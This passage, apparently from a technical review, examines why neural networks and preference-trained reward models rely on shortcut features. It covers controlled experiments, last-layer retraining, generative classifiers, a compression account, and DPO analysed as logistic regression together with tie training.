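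Muon, a newer optimiser, equalises the singular values of each update to a weight matrix. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines how optimisers' simplicity bias matters. In Saxe and colleagues' idealised network, equalised updates would make strong and weak directions grow at the same speed, so the weak ones would reach their smaller final values first. Results about the order of learning under gradient descent may therefore not apply to other optimisers.

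Pretraining is a larger gap, because most of the theory assumes random or uniformly small initial weights, while reward models usually start from a language model that has already learned many features. In a layered network, a path that is already strong grows faster. Suppose pretraining has left layer weights of 1 on the two-layer path for x₂ and 0.1 on the path for x₁. Gradient descent without a penalty, stopped at a margin of 3.36, then gives w₂ = 2.74 and w₁ = 0.21. The smaller feature, x₂, now contributes more to the margin than the larger one, x₁ (2.74 compared with 0.62).

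Pretraining can therefore protect a core feature or entrench a shortcut, depending on which path it has strengthened. If later training barely changes the internal features, the linear results may again be a good approximation when applied to the features and scales that pretraining produced. Availability then depends on the network's whole history as well as the new training data, and researchers have to measure it in the trained model.

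## Controlled experiments on which features networks use and keep

Using the theory to predict which feature a model will rely on requires knowing how large, complex and reliable each feature is. Nobody knows this for photographs or text, so researchers have built datasets in which they set these properties themselves. They can then work out what the best possible classifier would do and compare a trained network with it.

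### Two features with separate predictivity and scale

Hermann and colleagues generated each example from two hidden numbers, a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s. Within each class, both are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Each value's mean is +μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the size of μ sets the predictivity. The value's sign matches the label 90% of the time when μ = 1.28 and 85% when μ = 1.04. To make the input, they multiplied each number by its own scale and its own random direction in 100 dimensions, then added the results.

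The optimal classifier is linear, and its decisions do not depend on the scales. For predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, it gives the core value about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut value and is 90.7% accurate. Using the core value alone would give 90% accuracy. A network that used only the shortcut would get 85% on an ordinary test, less than six points below the optimum.

To measure reliance, they had each network classify 900 combinations of the two values on an even grid, where the features disagree as often as they agree. If ŷ is the network's answer (+1 or −1), its reliance on the shortcut is

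|average of ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ · sign(z_c)|.

Reliance is +1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

The default network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut's predictivity was 0.85 but its scale was 64 times that of the core feature, the networks still had a shortcut bias. Hermann and colleagues conclude that a network can prefer the less predictive feature if that feature is available enough.

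A network with a positive bias relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but it may still rely more on the core feature. At predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a network relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature only if its bias is above 0.67. One network illustrated in the paper has a bias of 0.53. In this setting, that bias would mean a reliance of −0.14, far from optimal but still slightly in favour of the core feature.

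These networks used a squared-error loss, and the paper lists no weight decay for them, so the bias does not require logistic loss or an explicit penalty.

Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Networks with ReLU or tanh units also had a larger bias than linear networks of the same size (here both predictivities were 0.9 and the scale ratio was 32). The linear networks had only a small bias because the features in this data sometimes disagree, which leaves a single best linear fit. A linear network that trains for long enough will approach that fit whatever the scales. In the earlier two-feature example, the features always agreed, so the data didn't favour any particular division of the weight, and the weight could split 9 to 1 between them.

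Networks also relied too much on the shortcut when both features had the same scale but the core feature had first passed through a random network of up to several layers.

They also turned the two values into pictures of a circle and a square at random positions, with the colour of each shape giving the value of one feature. An 18-layer image network relied more on the larger shape when both were equally predictive, and the bias grew with the difference in size. At a size ratio of 4, the network was biased towards the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues suggest that image networks may rely on backgrounds partly because backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

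### What the kernel theorem establishes

Hermann and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem about very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime. It assumes that examples of the same class differ very little, and it uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU network's kernel. The theorem is about how sensitive a network's pattern of outputs is to rescaling each feature. The two sensitivities are always equal in a linear network, but in a ReLU network the feature with the larger product of scale and μ has the larger sensitivity. If the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, the shortcut would have the larger sensitivity once its scale was more than 1.24 times that of the core feature.

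The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The sensitivities are derivatives, and those of the two features first differ at the ninth order. At a scale ratio of 64, that difference is only about 10⁻¹⁰, although the experiments showed a clear bias at that ratio.

The theorem also shows less about linear networks than their equal sensitivities suggest. It gives the network's output as proportional to a_s²μ_s z_s + a_c²μ_c z_c, where a_s and a_c are the two scales. A larger feature still contributes more, in proportion to the square of its scale, as in the 9 to 1 split. The sensitivities are equal because rescaling a feature multiplies the whole output by a constant, which doesn't affect the measure. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that linear networks can have little bias.

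### Complex features that have no effect on the output

Earlier experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) had found more extreme behaviour. The paper defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. The simplest feature was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold could separate them. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

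One dataset had one linear feature and 49 slab features, each of which could identify the class perfectly. To test which features the networks relied on, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values between examples, which removes its link with the label. Shuffling all 49 slab features had no effect on how well the networks separated the classes, whereas shuffling the linear feature reduced them to chance. The result was the same with 249 slab features. When the researchers removed the linear feature from the training data, the same networks learned the slab features and classified every example correctly, so they had enough units and data to use the slab features.

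The pattern also held for images that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images by the digit alone, although one scored 95.4% when trained on only the photographs.

In these datasets, the simple feature already classifies every example, so the complex ones can only increase the margin. Shah and colleagues also tested a case where ignoring the complex features lowered accuracy. They made the linear feature uninformative in 10% of examples, so it could predict at most 95% of labels, while 7-slab features still predicted all of them. The networks scored 94% to 95% on new examples and still did not use the slab features. They scored 98% to 99.9% on the training data, so they must have memorised most of the uninformative examples. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight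 decay did not change this.

Averaging several networks did not help either, because each had learned the same simple feature. This limits the multi-view hypothesis, under which separately trained networks learn different features. That can happen when the features are about equally easy to learn, but when one is much simpler than the rest, the networks may all learn it regardless of their random starting weights.

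In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks to classify coloured, textured shapes by colour, shape or texture, then used probes to test how well each layer's activations revealed all three properties. Before training, a probe could already read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, and shape and texture well above chance. Training made the property that determined the label easier to read and the other two harder, though probes could still read them above chance.

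When two properties both predicted the label perfectly, one always ended up much easier to read than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape easier than texture, as in the untrained networks. Sometimes the less readable property was harder to read than before training, so training had weakened a valid feature, whereas in the linear examples a weak feature's weight only grew too slowly.

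In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on 32-bit strings. The easy feature was a linear function of the first 16 bits, and the hard feature was a nonlinear function of the other 16. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The networks relied on it when the easy feature was uninformative, but relied more on the easy feature once it matched the label 80% of the time. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only from networks that were using it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. The networks trained on only 256 examples, so the result may not hold with more data.

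### Whether an unused feature is lost

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that when a core feature has little influence on a network's output, the hidden layers usually still represent it, and a retrained final layer can use it.

The first experiment used the bird images, which are made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. A network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached 73.8% accuracy on the worst group after training on these images, and 93.7% when tested on the birds against plain grey. When every training background matched, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% on grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. The biased networks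 could therefore recognise the birds almost as well as this one, but the background often outweighed the bird in their final score.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the joined images of Shah and colleagues, along with versions that replaced the photograph with a second digit or an item of clothing. When the simple digit matched every training label, the networks again got every conflicting test image wrong. But a new logistic classifier, fitted to the last convolutional layer on balanced data, still identified the second digit or the clothing with high accuracy. It did much worse with the cars and trucks, which differ most from the simple digit in complexity. When the simple digit matched only 95% or 99% of the training labels, the new classifier came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three datasets.

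A few exceptions can have a large effect because the error on them stays high, so they keep increasing the weights on the core feature. The earlier experiments used perfectly reliable shortcuts and so had no exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues show that a few exceptions are often enough to preserve the core feature. They do not dispute the earlier results or Hermann and Lampinen's finding that some features disappear.

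Their repair, called deep feature reweighting, discards the last layer's weights and fits new ones on a small held-out dataset in which every group is equally common. The new weights come from logistic regression with an L1 penalty, averaged over ten random balanced samples. They compared it with group DRO, which retrains the whole network while giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is the presence of negative words such as "never".

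| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new final weights | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, new final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA hair colour | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

In a 2022 follow-up cited by Kirichenko and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues found that across several such problems, ordinary training produced features that were highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO.

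We would expect this if much of the undertraining happens in the last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of features, as in the linear theory. Hermann and colleagues found related evidence when they froze a pretrained image network and trained only a new final layer on bird images. The resulting classifier still depended on the background.

But the repair changes the data as well as the weights. In the balanced dataset, the background no longer predicts the label, so even an optimal classifier would stop using it. The improvement shows that the core feature was available, but not that the original weights were wrong for the original data. Refitting the last layer on the original training images also worked less well than refitting it on held-out images. A likely reason is that the network has already fitted its training images, including the exceptions, so they contain little evidence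 that its weights are wrong.

Refitting only the last layer also cannot fix everything. On images whose shape and texture indicate different objects, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%, so most of the increase here required changing the earlier layers.

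Pretraining may account for much of the success on the bird images. Li and colleagues trained every network from scratch, and ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of only 32.2% on birds, compared with 74.9% after pretraining. The two papers also tuned their networks differently. Li and colleagues tested a form of last-layer retraining too, which scored 31.6%, but it was a much weaker fix because it had no group labels and could balance only the classes. The result therefore does not refute the claim that balanced data can recover the core feature, but it does show that developers need to know the shortcut, or at least have data in which it fails.

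### Replacing the discriminative objective

Li and colleagues built generative classifiers from neural networks to test whether undertraining comes from fitting the label alone. For text, the network learns to predict each word of a comment after a marker for the comment's class. It classifies a new comment by computing the comment's probability with each marker and picking the class that gives the highest one. For images, a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from pictures) denoises a noisy copy of the image once for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the smallest error.

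The researchers chose all settings by accuracy on ordinary data, without using knowledge of the shortcuts. "Shifted" in the table means the worst group for birds, CelebA and comments; a new hospital for the cell slides; and the worst region in a later period for the satellite images.

| Task | Ordinary test, discriminative | Ordinary test, generative | Shifted test, discriminative | Shifted test, generative |
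|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA hair colour | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Cell slides | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The models in the image experiments differ in architecture as well as objective. The diffusion model had 395 million weights and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million, although larger discriminative networks did no better on the birds.

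The comments allow a cleaner comparison, because Li and colleagues changed the same network's objective just by moving the class marker. With the marker at the end, the network learned to predict the class from the comment, and its worst-group accuracy was 35.7%. Training it to predict the words as well made almost no difference (35.4%), so learning to model text is not enough to improve worst-group accuracy. With the marker at the start, the network learned to predict the comment from the class. Worst-group accuracy rose to 61.4%, but average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. Some of the gain may therefore come from trading one kind of mistake for another, for example by flagging more comments as toxic.

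They also measured the size of the gradient during training. In the discriminative network, the gradient on examples where the shortcut worked soon vanished, as gradient starvation predicts. In the generative network, the gradient stayed about the same whether or not the shortcut worked, and even grew slightly. This doesn't show that the generative network was learning the core feature, because a generative model can always make an individual example more probable, so its gradient would persist either way.

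A simpler experiment shows when the generative approach fails. The core feature is normally distributed around the label with standard deviation 0.15. The shortcut equals the label times B in 90% of examples and minus that in the rest, and about a thousand other features are noise. The generative method is linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve with the same spread to each class. It weights each feature by the distance between the class means divided by the variance within a class. With plenty of data, the core feature contributes 2/0.15² = 89 to the score at its typical value of 1, and the shortcut contributes 2 × 0.8/0.36 = 4.4. B cancels out, so making the shortcut larger does not increase its influence.

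In the experiment, this method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands to stop relying on it. But when Li and colleagues raised the core feature's standard deviation to 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted tests. The core feature's contribution then falls to 5.6, barely above the shortcut's 4.4. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time should contribute only 2.2, the logarithm of 9, but the method doubles this because it uses a bell curve, which poorly describes a feature with only two values.

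The discriminative objective therefore contributes to shortcut reliance, but replacing it does not always help. Generative classifiers help most when the core feature is consistent and there is much noise to overfit. They also need more compute, because they require at least one pass through the network for each class.

### When more data removes a shortcut, and when it adds one

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A description has two parts: the model, and whatever is needed to correct its predictions. If the model takes L bits to describe and leaves an average of h bits of uncertainty about each label, the total for N examples is

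L + N · h.

The penalty for a model's complexity is fixed, but the penalty for its errors grows with the amount of data. A simple model therefore has the lower total penalty until there is enough data for a more accurate model's smaller errors to outweigh its extra complexity.

Suppose a colour shortcut matches the label 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. A core feature leaves no uncertainty but takes 1,000 more bits to describe. The core feature gives the shorter total description once there are more than 1,000/0.81, or about 1,230, examples. If the shortcut matched 90% of labels, it would leave only 0.47 bits per label, and the core feature would give the shorter total only after about 2,130 examples.

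More data can also have the opposite effect. In Marty and colleagues' second case, a network must judge whether a handwritten digit is at least 5, but 15% of the labels are wrong. The images come from two sources in which the colours have opposite meanings, so colour alone is useless. Each image also has one of 50 random watermarks specific to its source. A network that memorises all 100 watermarks can identify the source, interpret the colour and predict every training label, including the wrong ones. If this takes 1,000 bits more than reading the digit, it becomes worthwhile at about 1,640 examples. Beyond that point, memorising the watermarks gives a better model of the training data, but that model fails on images from a new source.

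The theory was tested by training small networks with two hidden layers on different amounts of data and recording when the dominant feature changed. In the first case, networks switched from colour to the digit as the data grew. In the second, they relied on the digit at intermediate data sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones. The switch to the digit took less data when colour was less predictive, and the switch to the watermark took more data when the set of watermarks was larger. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

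Marty and colleagues measured the bit counts in that test by training the same kind of network on data in which only one feature was informative, then adding up its excess loss while it was learning. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this network learns from few examples. The theory correctly predicts what happens when features compete, based on how quickly the network learns each one alone, but it does not explain why some take longer to learn. It also assumes that a model uses one set of features or another, whereas the real networks shifted gradually between them.

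The compression account explains some of the earlier disagreements. When a simple feature predicts every label, a complex one cannot shorten the description, so no amount of data will make the network switch. This fits the results of Shah and colleagues with perfect shortcuts. Their linear feature with 10% uninformative examples is harder for the account to explain, because the slab features would save about 0.1 bits per example, so the network should switch to them given enough data. If the slabs took 5,000 more bits to describe, the switch would need about 50,000 examples. Shah and colleagues had enough data for a network to learn the slabs when no other feature was available, but the account predicts a switch from the linear feature only when there is enough data for the total savings to exceed the extra description length.

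It also separates two problems that look the same on a shifted test. With too little data, the network fails to use a core feature that would have predicted the training labels better, whereas with a great deal of data, it uses the watermark because the watermark is the best predictor of those labels. Only the first problem can be a case of undertraining, and more data of the same kind helps only with that one.

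### From built features to photographs

Experiments on constructed data can establish a cause because researchers can change one property at a time. When Hermann and colleagues changed only a feature's scale, the network's reliance on that feature changed, so predictivity cannot fully explain which features networks use. Kirichenko and colleagues varied only how often the shortcut failed and found that this determined whether the core feature could be recovered.

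This is much harder to do with photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on bird images in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than in an optimal classifier. A test on celebrity photographs, with attractiveness as the label and smiling as the second feature, gave a similar result. The researchers conclude that the background and the smile must be more available than the core features.

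That conclusion depends on how well any classifier could recognise the core feature, the bird, from the pixels. If recognition errors meant that the bird matched the label 94% of the time instead of 99%, its ideal weight would fall from 4.6 to 2.8, just below the 2.9 for a background that matches 95% of the time. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be a reasonable response to birds that are hard to recognise.

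Hermann and colleagues also altered the backgrounds by removing patches or colour, or by adding noise. Networks trained on the altered images relied more on the bird, which confirms that these properties of the background affect reliance. But a background with missing patches is also harder to identify as land or water, so it is less reliable as well as less available. No edit to a photograph separates availability from reliability as cleanly as the two-number experiment did, where the researchers could change scale without changing reliability.

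There is also no agreed way to list the features in a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They define one only for networks with one hidden layer. Without a list of features, nobody can say how often natural data contains a shortcut 64 times as large as the core feature, or one that always predicts the correct label in training. The experiments show that these conditions can make networks rely on shortcuts, but measuring how common the conditions are requires evidence from the data and models that developers use.

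## Theory and controlled tests of preference training

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 as a way to train a chatbot on human comparisons without first fitting a reward model. If the policy's features are fixed, DPO is logistic regression, so the linear theory applies to it directly. Researchers have tested the result on artificial preference data.

### DPO as logistic regression

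For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] ),

where π is the policy in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting policy. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting policy.

A log-linear policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where φ is the list of the response's features and θ the list of weights. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the ratio. Writing Δφ for the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, the loss becomes

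−log σ(β(θ − θ_ref) · Δφ).

With w = β(θ − θ_ref), this is log(1 + exp(−w · Δφ)), the logistic loss of a linear reward model. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this reduction.

The parameter β controls how far the policy moves from its starting point, but it does not act like a weight penalty here. The data determine the best w regardless of β, and the policy's weights change by w/β. If the best w is (1, 0.2), the weights change by (1, 0.2) when β is 1 and by (10, 2) when β is 0.1, so the balance between the two features stays the same.

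β affects that balance only when something else limits training. Weight decay of strength λ on θ − θ_ref amounts to weight decay of strength λ/β² on w, so a penalty of 0.001 acts like 0.1 when β is 0.1. For a given step size, w also grows β² times as fast, so a small β has an effect like stopping early.

### Two routes to shortcut weight

The best w has no general formula, so Moya and colleagues replace the error σ(−m) with the straight line ½ − m/4. This is accurate to within about 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1. Setting the average slope of the loss to zero gives

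Σw = 2μ,

where μ is the average of Δφ and Σ is the matrix of average products of its entries. For one core feature and one shortcut, let a and b be the average squares of their differences and c the average product. The shortcut's weight is then

w_s = 2(aμ_s − cμ_c)/(ab − c²).

Moya and colleagues link each term to one way a shortcut gains weight. The μ_s term is mean bias, which arises when preferred responses have more of the shortcut on average. Every error is ½ at the start of training, so the first step moves the shortcut's weight in proportion to μ_s. The c term is correlation leakage, which arises when the shortcut and core differences are correlated. According to their Theorem 4.1, if μ_s or c is nonzero, the shortcut's weight is "generically" nonzero, even with unlimited data. They define "generically" as outside a measure-zero set of problem instances, so a randomly drawn μ and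 Σ would almost never be an exception.

The leakage term has a minus sign, so a positive correlation between the shortcut and the core feature lowers the shortcut's weight. If preferred responses are better on the core feature, and the shortcut usually accompanies it, they should also have more of the shortcut. If they don't, the labels favor less of the shortcut among responses that are equal on the core feature, and a negative weight is accurate.

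### When the two terms cancel

Moya and colleagues also assume that changing a shortcut feature while holding the core features fixed doesn't change people's preferences. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model on the core features alone, with weights v. A classifier with weights v on the core features and zero on the shortcuts then gives every label its true probability, so no classifier has a lower average loss. If Σ is invertible, this optimum is unique, so exact logistic regression with unlimited data and no penalty gives the shortcuts no weight, however strongly they correlate with the core features.

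The linearised formula agrees. Let the core and shortcut differences between two responses be normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let the log-odds of preferring a response equal its core advantage. Preferred responses then have an average core advantage of 0.413 and an average shortcut advantage of 0.8 × 0.413 = 0.331. The equations are

w_c + 0.8w_s = 0.826

0.8w_c + w_s = 0.661,

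and their solution is w_c = 0.826 and w_s = 0. Mean bias contributes +1.84 to the shortcut's weight and leakage contributes −1.84. The approximation underestimates the core weight, which should be 1, but gets the shortcut's weight right.

This result does not require normal distributions. When margins are small, as the linearisation requires, Bradley-Terry labels make μ approximately half of Σ times the true weights. Solving Σw = 2μ then returns the true weights, including those that are zero. The theorem holds only "generically", meaning outside a set of measure zero, and every dataset of this kind falls in that set. The theorem assumes that μ and Σ can vary separately, but annotators who judge by the core features alone make μ depend on Σ.

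The result holds even if the labels don't follow Bradley-Terry, as long as the shortcut's average difference is a linear function of the core differences, as it is with normal distributions. What remains of the shortcut after subtracting that function is noise unrelated to the label. Adding noise to the score can only raise the average of a convex loss, so the best classifier has zero weight on the shortcut.

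In reply to a related concern, Moya and colleagues write that their theory needs only the statistics of the feature differences, not the Bradley-Terry model. They also write that they call a feature spurious because it should not determine the policy's behaviour, not because it cannot influence annotators. On that reading, the theorem is correct and covers data in which the labels depend on the shortcut. But the model it describes then fits its labels well, and the fault lies in the labels. This reading is also hard to reconcile with their assumption that shortcuts leave preferences unchanged.

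### What breaks the cancellation

This no longer holds with a weight penalty, as in the earlier ridge regression example. For the same data, a ridge penalty of strength 0.1 on w gives the linearised solution w_c = 0.48 and w_s = 0.20.

Stopping training early has a similar effect, because under the linearised equations, gradient descent from zero first raises the shortcut's weight and later removes it. With a correlation of 0.8, the shortcut's weight peaks at 34% of the core feature's final weight, when the core feature's own weight has reached only 58% of its final value.

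The cancellation also fails if the shortcut adds information about the label that the model can't get from the core features. This may happen because annotators like longer answers. But it can also happen when they ignore length, if the model measures quality imperfectly. Suppose that in the example the model's measurement of the core difference includes independent noise of variance 0.5. The best estimate of the true core difference is then 0.42 times the noisy measurement plus 0.47 times the shortcut. The shortcut gets the larger weight even though it influenced no annotator. Since no real model measures quality perfectly, this is probably the best argument for the practical conclusion of Moya and colleagues.

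Finally, if the shortcut always accompanies a core feature, Σ is not invertible and their effects can't be separated using the data. Moya and colleagues use such a case in a small reward-learning experiment, with one core feature whose true weight is 0.1 and one shortcut whose true weight is zero. Whenever the two options in a comparison differ in either feature, they differ by the same amount in both. Gradient descent starting from zero therefore gives the features equal weights, and adding more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change this.

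### How the linear experiments generated their data

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on linear models with five core and five shortcut features. In the main setup, labels depended on the full feature difference, including the shortcuts, so the model that learned shortcut weights was recovering part of the labeling rule.

The experiment also had three versions that differed in how the data were generated. One drew winner-minus-loser differences directly from a normal distribution with a non-zero mean μ and covariance C. This is equivalent to using Bradley-Terry annotators with weights 2C⁻¹μ, which are usually non-zero for the shortcuts. Another used annotators who explicitly relied on both kinds of feature. In both versions, the learned shortcut weights came close to the predictions, after a correction for large margins in the second.

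The remaining version is the relevant test because its annotators used only the core features, and the shortcuts were correlated with those features. The shortcut weights rose above the predictions and then drifted down, but were still above them after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation to hold. But the approximation itself also predicts a rise followed by a fall for a shortcut whose final weight is zero.

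This account does not as easily explain why accuracy levelled off just below chance, with up to 50,000 training pairs, on a test that reversed the sign of the shortcuts. The listed settings for this test draw labels from the core features alone and give a shortcut correlation of 0.75. If the shortcuts were only correlated with core features of the same size, even an extreme weight penalty would leave the core and shortcut weights in the ratio 1 to 0.75. Reversing the shortcuts would then subtract 0.56 from a core contribution of 1, and accuracy would stay above chance. So the shortcuts were probably larger than the core features or carried extra information about the labels.

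### Whether more data helps

Moya and colleagues divide the loss in performance after a shift into two parts. The first, estimation error, comes from having a finite sample and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training pairs. The second is the gap between the weights that are best for the training data and those that are best for the new data, and collecting more pairs from the same source does not reduce it.

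The shortcut contributes to the gap only if it has nonzero weight and its link to the label changes. To a first approximation, the average log-likelihood changes by half the shortcut's weight times the change in μ_s.

The division holds for any method that converges as data accumulates, but the gap need not be large. If annotators judge by the core features alone and the conditions for the cancellation hold, the best weights are the same before and after the shift, so the gap is zero and more data helps. More data does not help when the shortcut carries real information about the training labels, as the watermarks did in the compression experiments.

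### Tie training

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs of equally good responses that differ in their shortcut features, and labeling the winner at random. This method, which they call tie training, leaves the loss function unchanged.

On a tie, the core features contribute nothing to the margin m. Random labels make m positive half the time and negative half the time, so the average loss is

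½ log(1 + exp(−m)) + ½ log(1 + exp(m)) ≈ log 2 + m²/8.

The minimum is at m = 0, where the shortcut has no effect. Ties therefore penalize squared scores, as spectral decoupling does, but only in the directions in which equally good responses differ. Weight decay, by contrast, would shrink the core weights as well.

Let α be the share of ordinary pairs, U the average squared shortcut difference in those pairs, and V the same quantity in the ties. If all the shortcut features vary equally and independently, tie training multiplies the size of the shortcut weights by at most

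αU / (αU + (1 − α)V).

With 30% ties and V = U, the limit is 0.7. If the ties differ more, so that V = 5U, it falls to 0.32. For this result, Moya and colleagues also assume that ties do not strengthen the pull towards the shortcuts by changing how the features interact.

With a single shortcut, the linearised equations give an exact ratio without that assumption. The ratio has the same form, but U is replaced by the part of the shortcut's variation that the core features don't account for. If U = V = 1 and the correlation with the core feature is 0.9, that part is 0.19. With 30% ties, the shortcut's weight then falls to 31% of its former size, well below the limit of 70%. Under this formula, ties alone never bring the weight to zero while ordinary pairs still favour the shortcut.

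In linear experiments with V = 5U, the measured shrinkage followed the formula. The core weights also moved towards those of a model trained without shortcuts, and the distance fell to about a fifth.

### Neural networks with hidden features

In the neural-network experiment, each item has a hidden quality, and labels follow a Bradley-Terry model on that quality. A fixed random network mixes ten core features, ten shortcut features and one further shortcut number, and a three-layer network learns to score items from these mixed inputs.

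Trained on ordinary pairs, the network scored about 25% when the shortcuts were reversed, and this barely changed between 2,000 and 128,000 training pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy on this reversed test reached about 70% at larger sample sizes, with no loss on the ordinary test, but ties helped little in small samples. They also reduced the accuracy gap between pairs where the shortcuts agreed with quality and pairs where they disagreed from about 0.7 to 0.45, so the network still relied considerably on the shortcuts.

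The settings limit what the result shows about undertraining. Each core feature is the quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so an average of all ten has an error of about 0.32. The extra shortcut number appears to be six times the quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives an error of 0.025. The best classifier for these labels would therefore rely almost entirely on the shortcut. The flat curve confirms that more data cannot remove an informative shortcut, but it does not show that the network neglected core features it should have used.

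### Hotel choices with a language model

Moya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion weights, to choose between two hotels described in text. A hotel's true value depends on its price, distance, star rating and the amenities that suit the user. Street number, floor, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees do not affect the true value, but in the training data they tracked it almost perfectly (a strength of 0.99).

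The model trained on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with added ties that made up 30% of the final dataset. The two hotels in each tie were nearly equal in value. In informative ties, one hotel had the highest shortcut values and the other the lowest, in random order. In uninformative ties, the shortcuts still followed the small difference in value. Each test set had 2,000 pairs, and the table shows accuracy in per cent.

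| Training data | Shortcuts as in training | Shortcuts decorrelated | Shortcuts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With informative ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The ordinary model scored 64% on the reversed test, which is above chance, so it had learned something about true value, although the shortcuts often outweighed it. Undertraining is a more plausible explanation here than in the neural-network experiment, because true value alone determines every training label. But to judge true value, the model has to combine price, distance and amenities for a particular user, while a new building or a large lobby is easy to recognize. Even an optimal version of this model might therefore use the shortcuts to some extent.

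With informative ties, the model did better on the reversed test than on the decorrelated one. A small remaining shortcut weight would produce this surprising result. In the reversed test, hotels with similar values also have similar shortcuts, so the shortcuts rarely change their order. In the decorrelated test, hotels with similar values can have very different shortcuts, so even a small weight can put the worse one ahead.

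The control with uninformative ties shows that the designed contrast explains only part of the improvement. Those ties produced 7.9 of the 8.9 points gained on the decorrelated test and 12.7 of the 22.5 points gained on the reversed test. Moya and colleagues attribute this to weak regularisation from the random labels and small differences in value. Extra training could also explain it, because the ties were added to the 5,000 ordinary pairs, giving the model about 2,100 more examples in its single pass through the data. The flat curve in the neural-network experiment counts against this, but training a language model on 2,100 more ordinary pairs would test it more directly.

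Only a modest amount of tie data was needed. In a separate comparison over five runs, accuracy on the reversed test rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10% of the dataset and by 22.3 points when they made up 50%.

### Objections to tie training

Ties weaken a correlation by adding data in which it is absent, as does any method that rebalances data, including the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues. With ties, though, nobody has to identify the shortcut. If equally good responses differ in tone, length and formatting, random labels penalise reliance on all three. A developer could instead collect pairs in which the better response has less of a known shortcut. Each such pair may be more effective, but too many would give the shortcut a negative weight, whereas the penalty from ties disappears when the weight reaches zero.

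A more serious difficulty is that someone has to judge which responses are equally good. Suppose a judge's rating equals true quality plus 0.3 times length. If the judge rates two responses equally and one is a unit longer, the longer one must be worse by 0.3. Training on such ties pushes the difference in the two responses' scores towards zero, but weights of 1 on quality and 0.3 on length already make it zero, so the ties would leave the judge's bias in place.

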